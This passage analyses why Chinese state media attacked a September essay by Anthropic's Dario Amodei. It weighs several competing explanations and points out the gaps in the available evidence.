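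To tell these explanations apart, we would need to see how state media report a warning from a company head who seeks no measures against China, and one from an independent scientist who wants tighter export controls. *Pacing the Frontier* is close to the first, because Amodei and other company leaders signed it, but state media's reaction to it is unknown. The table has no example of the second.

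Even a complete table would leave doubt about why the September essay was attacked. Only that essay had a hostile reception, so any feature unique to it fits the evidence. Amodei was about to sell shares, his company had barred Chinese-controlled customers, and an account close to officials had named Anthropic as an offender two weeks before. Each of these could explain the attacks about as well as the chip controls do. The table's blank cells may not be accidental either, since an outlet can ignore a warning it finds awkward, and silence is much harder to detect than an angry article.
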